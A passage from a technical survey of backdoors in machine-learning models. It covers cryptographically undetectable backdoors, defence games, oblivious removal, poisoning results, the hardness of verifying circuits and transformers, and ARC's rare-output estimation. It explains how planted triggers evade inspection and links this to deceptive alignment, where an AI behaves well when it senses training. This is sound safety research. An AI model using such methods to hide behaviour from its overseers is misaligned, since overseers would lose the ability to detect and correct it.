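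Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a network that decides on loans. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on applications it kept back. But a company that has planted a backdoor can sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor.

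### A change that queries cannot find

One of the theorems uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can efficiently forge one. The backdoored network checks each input for a valid signature and changes its behaviour if it finds one. On every other input, it gives the same output as the original network.

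Signature schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) do. Under that assumption, any training procedure has a backdoored version such that no efficient observer can find even one input where the backdoored network differs from the original. Seeing many inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help an observer make a new one. At a common security level, forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ operations with the best known methods.

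The triggers are hard to find even with the weights. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the signature check itself is hidden. An inspector who recognised the check inside a loan classifier could reject the network without knowing any trigger.

### Tampering that the weights do not show

The paper's white-box theorems concern random-feature models, which have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered weights from untampered ones, even given the training data. The trainer can still flip the network's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. This theorem relies on general lattices, so Anthropic's attack on structured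 lattices does not affect it.

That version uses hidden units that compute cosines. A version with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, relies on the planted clique conjecture. If each pair of n points is connected with probability one half, the largest clique, a group in which every pair is connected, has about 2·log n points. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a clique added at a random place if its size is well below √n. For a million points, natural cliques have at most about 40 members, and the conjecture applies to planted cliques with well under 1,000.

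*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no such algorithm for these smaller cliques. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses the conjecture to build public-key encryption. The conjecture offers weaker protection than most cryptographic assumptions, because trying every group of slightly more than 2·log n points finds the clique in quasi-polynomial time. For a million points, that still means trying more than 10¹⁹⁰ groups.

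These theorems show that the tampering is hidden, but they don't show that bad inputs are hard to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in the cosine version, an efficient algorithm without the secret can be better than the backdoor's owner at finding small changes that flip the answer, so the owner gains no special power.

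The paper's own construction gives the trainer such a power, and it works for deep networks. The first layer must use fixed random weights to compress n whole-number inputs into m numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. For any input, the trainer can then find a different one that produces almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any pair whose outputs are nearly as close.

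Even an observer with unlimited computing power can barely detect this tampering. Their advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1% when a million inputs (n) are compressed to 100 numbers (m). They could find the colliding pairs, but untampered networks of this kind contain them too.

### How much depth a backdoor needs

A random-feature model is shallow by design. If each number has O(log n) bits, TC0 circuits can compute the model's sums using the methods from the containment proofs and its cosines using a lookup table.

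Some signature schemes may take many serial steps to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for one lattice-based scheme fits in four layers of threshold and sine units, because it consists mostly of sums and remainders. London and Kanade's construction implies that a transformer with a fixed number of layers could do the same calculation, given logarithmic precision and enough padding. Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that the weights of their four-layer version hide the check.

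Triggers can be hard to find even in circuits that cannot count. The clause formulas in the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis are circuits of depth two, ignoring NOT gates, but deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula is NP-complete when each clause can contain three variables.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves a stronger result for networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units. The problem is to decide whether some setting of a few chosen inputs, such as a patch of pixels, forces a given answer whatever the other inputs are. A patch of 20 binary pixels has about a million settings. For each one, we would have to check that it forces the answer whatever the rest of the image contains, which is already as hard as certifying that a network is robust.

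Wurm shows that the whole problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. So even a perfect robustness checker, called polynomially many times, could not solve it unless that hierarchy collapses, and most theorists doubt that it does. The theorem does not rely on cryptography, but it concerns the worst case, and many networks may be easy to check. The 2022 theorems are about networks that an attacker generates at random from a particular distribution, and neither kind of result implies the other.

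Practical scanners often let pixels take any value between 0 and 1 so that they can search by gradient descent. Wurm gives an example of a small clean network that, at a pixel value of one half, treats both a statement and its negation as false, so the scanner finds a "trigger" that no real image could contain. This may be one reason such tools report triggers that nobody planted.

### What remains possible

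If these assumptions hold, no efficient test can decide for every network whether someone has planted a rare behaviour in it. But the theorems don't make any single output harder to compute, and one ordinary forward pass on a triggering input shows the behaviour. Finding such an input is difficult because there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts to try, and nothing indicates which ones trigger the behaviour.

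An average-case predictor can ignore a backdoor and still be right on nearly every input. Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs is a separate problem with its own algorithms.

Screening inputs as they arrive avoids the search, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models have no reliable filter that takes much less compute to run than the model itself.

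### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to judge the input in front of it. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class.
2. A referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
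4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible. For example, suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one special input. An attacker who knew the trigger could make it the special input of f, then choose an f* with a different special input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one special input and an unrelated random input.

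With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of answers. The defender labels random inputs with the function it received, then uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input from those examples. It repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer.

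If ε = 10⁻⁹ and d = 1 million, a sample of 200 million inputs has at most about a one in five chance of including any input that the attacker changed, so most samples reflect only the original behaviour. With enough repetitions, the proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 1.5%.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that instead, which makes the defence efficient too. But if the usual assumptions hold, TC0 contains pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn, so an efficient defence of this kind is not available for constant-depth networks in general.

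For circuits of any polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if cryptographers' assumptions about obfuscation hold. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that if two circuits have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Christiano and colleagues combine it with a pseudorandom function. The function's outputs on other inputs give no clue to the right answer on the trigger, and obfuscation hides the circuit's special treatment of the trigger. An efficient defender given both the circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing.

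This proof doesn't settle the question for a single forward pass, because it allows much deeper circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient defence for circuits of logarithmic depth. Such a defence would also work for TC0 circuits.

### Defence by looking at the mechanism

A defender can also win the game without learning the function. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, Christiano and colleagues can defend trees of polynomial size by evaluating the tree once and checking how deep the leaf is.

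Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in 10¹⁸. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the altered tree, then at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs reach the same two leaves and get the changed answer. So a + b must be at least 60, and one of the two leaves must have a depth of 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, and the defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

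Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the function computes its answer. Such a defence is harder to find for formulas. They describe a formula that goes wrong on a single input, although on random inputs each possible combination of values reaches each gate with probability at least 1/8. A monitor looking for unusual combinations at individual gates would miss the trigger. An equivalent formula has a part that is active on that input and almost never otherwise, so a defence might have to rewrite the formula first.

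### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To compute 17 + 58, we pick a random number, such as 40, and use the program to compute 17 + 40, 58 − 40, and then the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 57, 18 and 75. The program gets all three right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common final answer almost always gives the correct sum, even if we don't know which questions the program gets wrong.

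For a machine-learning model, the method replaces the suspicious input with several related random ones and computes the answer for the original input from the model's answers to them. Each random input looks ordinary, so it is unlikely to be a trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. A related method produces an entire clean model when the true function is close to a weighted sum of a few parities, as shallow decision trees are. Both methods only need to query the model.

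The proofs require no assumptions about the possibly malicious model, but they do require the task to have algebraic structure, which nobody has shown language to have. The defence's corrected answer is accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but it may be wrong on a particular input.

Other ways of removing backdoors can fail if the attacker anticipates them. Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a trigger that makes only a small change to the input, but the attacker can use one that makes a larger change. More training can also fail because, according to the 2022 paper, an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

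### Planted and learned structure

An attacker who sets the weights or the random numbers can install a rule that training would not find. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers lose this advantage if the rule for recognising triggers can reach the network only through the labels of its training examples. A training procedure that installs the rule from labels has learned it, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. It also follows that no efficient training procedure can install a rule that is too hard to learn.

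Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results modulo 1,024, and compare the total with 512. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the results were:

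| Rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| Hard | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82–87% of their training lists right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so this part of the experiment shows only that gradient descent fails to learn the rule, and other efficient algorithms might still learn it.

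The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an inspector usually lacks. Kaneko also tried getting labels from the backdoored model, using an existing tool that searches for likely triggers. The backdoor activated only when several fixed strings all appeared in the text. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, the defender mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

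A rare behaviour can therefore be easy to learn but hard to find. Given examples, a model can quickly learn to respond to one particular ten-token phrase, but someone who only queries the model may never find that phrase. Kaneko's result removes the cryptographic barrier to reconstructing such a rule from examples, but it doesn't show how to find the first example.

Hidden behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues study colliding pairs, which are pairs of inputs with unusually similar outputs. These pairs exist in honestly trained networks as a by-product of random weights, and no efficient algorithm can find them under the same assumptions. The proof requires a first layer that stays fixed during training, whereas training usually adjusts every layer of a language model. The collisions also need not be harmful.

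Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and behaves uncooperatively otherwise. They note that the analogy is imperfect because their attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger, while a trained model's uncooperative behaviour would come from the architecture and the data. Defences that learn a replacement model are also less reassuring against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem.

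They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but plausibly does produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. Someone inspecting a trained model may also have the training data and a record of the whole training run, which the defender in their game does not get. In their obfuscation proof, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

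## Algorithms that analyse a circuit without running it on every input

An inspector looking for a hidden trigger wants to know whether any input produces a certain output and, if so, what share of inputs do. For a circuit that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, deciding whether any input gives a 1 is called satisfiability, and estimating the share of inputs that do is called the circuit acceptance probability problem. Counting exactly how many inputs give a 1 would solve both problems.

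Exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ runs. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a ten-token prompt is 170 bits long, so searching every such prompt takes about 10⁵¹ runs. Random sampling estimates the share much faster, since 10,000 runs usually get within one percentage point. But that margin is too wide to distinguish a share of zero from one in a billion, and an unlucky sample can be further off. The algorithms that follow are deterministic.

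### Williams's shortcut for modular gates

In 2011 Ryan Williams found a method faster than exhaustive search for analysing constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and modular gates. A modular gate outputs 1 when the number of 1s among its inputs is a multiple of a fixed number. The class of such circuits, ACC0, contains AC0 and lies inside TC0.

The method relies on an older theorem that every ACC0 circuit of polynomial size can be written as g(P(x)), where P is a polynomial in the input bits x with whole-number coefficients and g is a lookup table that turns P's value into the circuit's output. P has only n^((log n)^c) of the 2ⁿ possible terms, for some constant c.

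OR gates are hard to rewrite as polynomials, because the exact polynomial for an OR of 40 bits has about a trillion terms. A much simpler random test checks whether a random subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. The number is never odd if every bit is 0, and it is odd half the time if any bit is 1. Twenty such tests together miss a 1 about once in a million tries, and they combine into a polynomial of degree 20, working modulo 2, however many inputs the gate has. Each level of gates multiplies the degree, so the circuit has to have constant depth.

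To remove the remaining errors, the proof repeats the tests with different subsets and takes a majority vote. That requires counting how many of a list of whole numbers are odd. Their sum doesn't give this count. For example, 3, 5 and 2 add up to 10, but only two of them are odd. The proof therefore first applies the polynomial f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ to each number, which turns every odd number into one that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and every even number into a multiple of 4. For 3, 5 and 2 it gives −27, −175 and −4. These add up to −206, which leaves remainder 2, so two of the numbers were odd. Longer lists need a larger modulus, and applying f a second time raises it to 16, and a third time to 256.

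A program can then evaluate P on all inputs together. Take P = 3 + 2x − y + 4xy, and write its coefficients in the order 1, x, y, xy:

| Step | 1 | x | y | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Add each entry without x to its partner with x | 3 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Add each entry without y to its partner with y | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The last row holds the values of P at (x, y) = (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With n variables, the computation takes n rounds of 2ⁿ⁻¹ additions, or n/2 additions per input, regardless of how many gates the circuit had.

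Williams uses fewer than 2ⁿ steps by checking inputs in groups. He picks k of the input bits and builds a larger circuit on the other n − k bits that outputs 1 if any setting of the k bits satisfies the original circuit. Rewriting the larger circuit as a polynomial and computing its table of values takes roughly 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, and each entry shows whether any of 2ᵏ inputs satisfies the original. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, one entry takes 490 additions and covers about a million inputs. The larger circuit contains 2ᵏ copies of the original, so k must be small enough to keep the polynomial sparse. In the theorem, k is a small power of n.

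If k were √n, the number of steps in a search over 170-bit prompts would fall by a factor of about 8,000, from 10⁵¹ to 10⁴⁷, which is still far too many to run.

### Why threshold gates resist

No comparable method works for majority gates. The random tests replace an OR of a million bits with a polynomial of degree 20, but a majority gate on a million bits needs one of degree at least about 1,000, the square root of the number of inputs.

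For a depth-two circuit with m threshold gates feeding a majority gate, a polynomial of degree about √m in those gates' outputs is enough. It can have on the order of m^√m terms, so the method saves time only while √m is well below n. It therefore works for n^1.9 gates but fails at n². Researchers reached this limit in 2016 and did not improve on it for a decade.

Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, raised the limit to n^(2.5−ε) gates, for any ε > 0. They fix most of the input bits, which settles the output of most gates. For example, suppose a gate checks whether at least half of a million bits are 1, and we set all but 100 of them at random. The number of 1s among the fixed bits typically differs from half a million by several hundred, so the 100 free bits can change the gate's output only about 8% of the time. Most ways of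 fixing the bits leave at most n^(2−ε/2) gates undecided, which is few enough for the polynomial method.

There are nearly 2ⁿ ways to fix the bits, and each leaves a different circuit. Chen and colleagues prove that n^(10·log n) polynomials are enough for nearly all of these circuits. The algorithm evaluates the polynomials in advance and looks up the right one for each circuit. It skips the few circuits where too many gates remain undecided, so it estimates the share of accepted inputs instead of counting them. It takes 2^(n − n^δ) steps in total, where δ is a positive constant that depends on ε, and its error shrinks to zero as n grows.

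The gain appears only for very large n. With 1,000 input bits and logarithms to base 2, n^(10·log n) is about 10²⁹⁹, roughly a hundredth of the about 10³⁰¹ runs that exhaustive search takes.

Known algorithms for deeper threshold circuits work only on circuits with very few wires. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an open-problem page last checked in August 2026, lists a 2016 algorithm for circuits of depth d with n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, where c is a constant above 1. That is fewer than the n² wires that a single attention head needs. For depth-three threshold circuits of arbitrary polynomial size, the page lists no algorithm that substantially improves on exhaustive search.

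The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October don't fill this gap. A program can turn a circuit into a clause formula by adding a variable for each gate, but the running time then depends on the number of gates as well as the number of inputs. The algorithms help when a circuit with n inputs has about n two-input gates, but with n² gates their guaranteed time is far worse than 2ⁿ.

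### What a small speed-up would prove

A satisfiability algorithm for TC0 that beat 2ⁿ by more than every fixed power of n would settle a major open question. Williams's argument is a proof by contradiction about NEXP, the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time:

1. Suppose polynomial-size TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NEXP. An earlier theorem then implies that every "yes" answer has a proof regular enough for a small circuit to describe. Given a position in the proof, the circuit outputs the symbol there.
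2. A checker can guess this small circuit instead of the exponentially long proof. It builds a second circuit that outputs 1 at any position where the proof contains a mistake.
3. The proof is valid if no position makes the second circuit output 1. This is a satisfiability question with slightly more than n input bits, and the fast algorithm answers it in less than 2ⁿ steps.
4. This would speed up checking for every problem whose proofs take about 2ⁿ steps to check, which a time hierarchy theorem rules out.

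The second circuit has a few times log n extra input bits, which multiply the number of positions by a power of n. The speed-up has to exceed that factor, so a fixed 1,000-fold speed-up wouldn't be enough.

Williams used his algorithm to prove that ACC0 doesn't contain NEXP. Chen and colleagues use theirs to derive a function in E^NP that depth-two threshold circuits cannot compute with n^(2.5−ε) gates. E^NP is the class of problems solvable in 2^(O(n)) steps by a computer that can get answers to NP questions in a single step each. The theorem leaves open whether depth-two threshold circuits with n³ gates could compute everything in this large class.

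Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, gives a lower bound of about n³/(log n)¹² on the number of wires, rather than gates, in depth-two circuits. The logarithmic factor greatly reduces this bound. For a million input bits, with base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives only about 250 wires.

The failure to find a shortcut for TC0 is weak evidence that none exists. Finding one would prove a lower bound that researchers have tried and failed to prove for decades, so we would expect a shortcut to be hard to find even if it exists.

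### Verifying a transformer on texts of any length

Analysis becomes much harder when the question covers inputs of every length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies networks with hard attention, which copies one position's vector and so cannot even compute majority. Even for these networks, deciding whether a given network accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no algorithm can decide this with polynomial memory.

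The proof uses a small network to check a very long text. Suppose the text lists the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a symbol, as in 0000a, 0001b, 0010a. At each entry, attention fetches the previous one and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. With N-bit numbers, the network's size grows only polynomially in N, but the text must have 2ᴺ entries.

A sequence of such lists can record a computer's run, with each list giving the memory's contents at one step. The network checks a memory cell by using attention to find the latest earlier entry with the same number, which is the same cell one step before. It accepts only a complete and correct record. If the computer counts through every setting of a 1,024-bit memory, the shortest text the network accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ lists.

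Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two of these networks always give the same answer is equally hard. So no efficient method could confirm every case in which a smaller network exactly predicts a larger one. They also cite a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for softmax networks without position encodings if precision is finite but unbounded.

Limiting the input length makes the problem much easier. One run is then enough to confirm a proposed trigger, so the search for one is in NP, though exhaustive search still takes 2ⁿ runs. The hardness also comes from networks built to check huge counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify.

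### Estimating rare outputs in language models

An approximate answer for typical networks could take much less computation than a guaranteed answer for every network. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a particular, rarely chosen token is a transformer's top-scoring next token on inputs from a specified distribution.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which a rare output is common, then weights the samples to correct for the change. Suppose a model produces a certain token only after a word that occurs in one text in a million. We can sample texts so that half contain the word, and count each of those as two millionths of a text. If 15% of the samples produce the token, its estimated rate in the original distribution is 3 in 10 million. A thousand runs of the model are enough for this estimate.

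The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to the network's internal vectors on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token. If the network outputs the token only when some internal quantity is at least five standard deviations above its mean, the estimated rate under a normal distribution is about one in 3.5 million. The method can give this estimate even if no sampled input came close to that threshold.

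Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that the methods that read the network's internals also beat plain sampling. Both approaches can fail on hidden triggers. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which cryptography can make infeasible. Extrapolation assumes that the fitted distribution still holds far from the data, and a backdoor would break that assumption.

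### Weights against sampling in random networks

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal, the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output by sampling N runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N. According to the principle, an estimator that works from the weights can be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time, if it also receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the weights.

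ARC calls such an estimator "mechanistic" but has not formally defined the term. The main rule is that the estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all hundred that were tested. If the explanation suggests an average of 0 on the rest, the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an early success with random half-spaces. A half-space is the set of inputs whose weighted sum is at least zero, so a depth-two threshold circuit can test whether a point lies in several of them by taking an AND of threshold gates. ARC's method matches sampling at estimating how often a random point lies in all the half-spaces. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to random clause formulas and other problems. These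 are average-case results for random circuits, so they don't give the worst-case algorithms that Williams's argument needs.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer.

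For example, if a value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, setting its negative values to zero gives a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds 0.5 times one such value to −0.2 times another, and the two values are independent. The neuron's input has mean 0.120 and variance 0.099. If we treat that input as normal, the neuron's average output after setting negative values to zero is 0.194. The exact answer is 0.167. The approximation is poor because a sum of two terms is far from normal, but a sum of 256 terms is usually much closer.

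The algorithm corrects the remaining error by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. For a layer of width 256, the fourth-order cumulants form a table of 4.3 billion entries. A compressed representation reduces this to about 17 million, ignoring constant factors.

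For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same squared error, where n is the network's width. The theorem applies when the target squared error is at most about 1/n², which sampling would need at least on the order of n² runs to reach.

They tested networks of width 256 with ReLU activations and got the true averages from 17 billion samples. At equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the results were:

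| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when tracking fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage was greater for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how often a final value exceeded 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, roughly one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

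Sampling still works better in several settings. The algorithm often takes longer on real hardware, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC has since launched a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

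### Trained networks and the no-coincidence conjecture

Trained networks are harder because a few specific high-order relationships can matter a lot. Suppose two internal values are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a third is always their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, so an algorithm that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and estimate that they are all +1 one time in eight, when the true rate is one in four.

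The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give the estimator advice about which relationships to track. This works only if a short explanation exists whenever a network does something surprising. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* formulates this assumption as a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map different inputs to different outputs.

We can call a reversible circuit on 3n bits surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

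The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, accepts every surprising circuit when given suitable advice, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

Allowing exceptions makes this much weaker than requiring proofs. From any ordinary circuit C, we can build a reversible circuit that keeps its last n bits unchanged if C outputs 1 and flips them all otherwise. The new circuit is surprising exactly when no input satisfies C. So if the checker had to reject every circuit that wasn't surprising, every unsatisfiable circuit would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

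The conjecture remains unproved. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the conjecture, with one further assumption, implies stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose testing the idea on wide random neural networks instead of reversible circuits. They prove that such a network's outputs are nearly independent exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition only if a constant is subtracted from it.

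Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the advice exists. Obfuscation could make the advice infeasible to find from the finished weights, so ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Its stronger version of the matching sampling principle requires an algorithm that builds the advice in about the time training takes. In 2026, ARC did not yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

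## Experiments on trained transformers answering in one pass

The theorems about a forward pass cover every possible setting of the weights, but training produces only one. A trained network may therefore fail at a task it could solve with different weights. It may also solve a task at every input length tested, even though no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve that task at all lengths. Researchers have observed both outcomes, most clearly in small networks on tasks with known theoretical limits.

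### Shortcuts to automata

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained shallow transformers to track the state of a finite automaton as it reads a string. They call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of symbols. A network with about log T layers can track any automaton through T symbols by combining neighbouring symbols in pairs. A fixed number of layers is enough if the automaton can be built from counters and resettable memory cells, but the automaton for the five-cup problem can't be built this way.

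One of the automata is a walker on a row of squares who stays put when a move would run into a wall. If there are four squares and the walker starts on square 1, four moves right and one move left take the walker through squares 2, 3, 4, 4 and 3. Adding up the moves gives square 4, because the sum includes the blocked move. A shallow network can instead find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up only the moves since then.

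The experiments used 19 automata and GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers. Each network had to output the state after every symbol in random strings of 100 symbols. It was trained on at most a million strings, far too few to memorise the task. For every automaton, the best of 20 networks was more than 99% accurate on new strings, even for the five cups. In networks trained on the walker, some attention heads located the most recent contact with a wall.

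The five-cup result doesn't contradict the theory, because combining 100 shuffles in pairs takes 14 layers and the largest networks had 16.

The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, while a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, stayed perfect. For parity, the transformers seemed to count the 1s and then convert the total to odd or even, and they failed on totals that were rare in training. Transformers trained to write out each state, with attention biased towards recent tokens, also stayed perfect on longer strings.

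A shortcut network predicts the result of a serial process in fewer serial steps, but it does more total work than running the automaton one symbol at a time. The automaton can therefore predict the network's output with less total work than running the network, and it matches that output more than 99% of the time on strings like those in training. Its predictions are less accurate on longer strings, because the network no longer simulates the automaton accurately.

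### Voting in a tree

The recursive majority task replaces each group of three bits with the group's majority value, and repeats this until one bit is left. For 110 110 000, the majorities are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1, although only four of the nine bits are 1s. The task is in NC1, and nobody knows whether it is in TC0.

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers with about 794,000 parameters on this task, using 20,000 random examples for each tree size. They compared them with a small network that sees only the share of 1s in the input:

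| Bits | Transformer | Network that sees only the share of 1s | Transformer also trained on each group's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| 81 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 99.36% |
| 243 | 70.7% | 70.6% | 77.2% |
| 729 | 68.4% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

Shuffling the bits barely changed the transformer's accuracy, so it had apparently learned to count 1s without using the tree. Adding tokens to mark the end of each group made no difference on its own. Accuracy improved only when the transformer was also trained to predict the result of each group's vote.

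Four layers are therefore enough for 27 and 81 bits, but training on the final answer alone had failed to find the right weights. The failure at 729 bits could come from too few layers, too little training or something else, and Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar do not claim that the task is impossible for the network.

Someone who knows that the network counts 1s can predict its answer on 729 bits by adding them up and checking whether more than half are 1s, while the forward pass takes more than a billion operations. This predictor would also reproduce most of the network's mistakes, unlike a program that evaluated the tree correctly. The experiments compare only overall accuracy, so they don't show exactly how often the count and the network agree on individual inputs.

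### A ceiling on answers without written steps

He and colleagues turn the TC0 theorem into a limit on accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can reach on inputs from a stated distribution. A transformer can score above the ceiling only with a chain of thought whose length grows with the input. They prove three consequences:

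- If filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's content, replaces the chain, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- No shallow circuit can closely imitate the chains of a model that scores above the ceiling. If the model scores 90% and the ceiling is 40%, the imitator's distribution of chains must differ from the model's by at least 50 percentage points on some set of chains.
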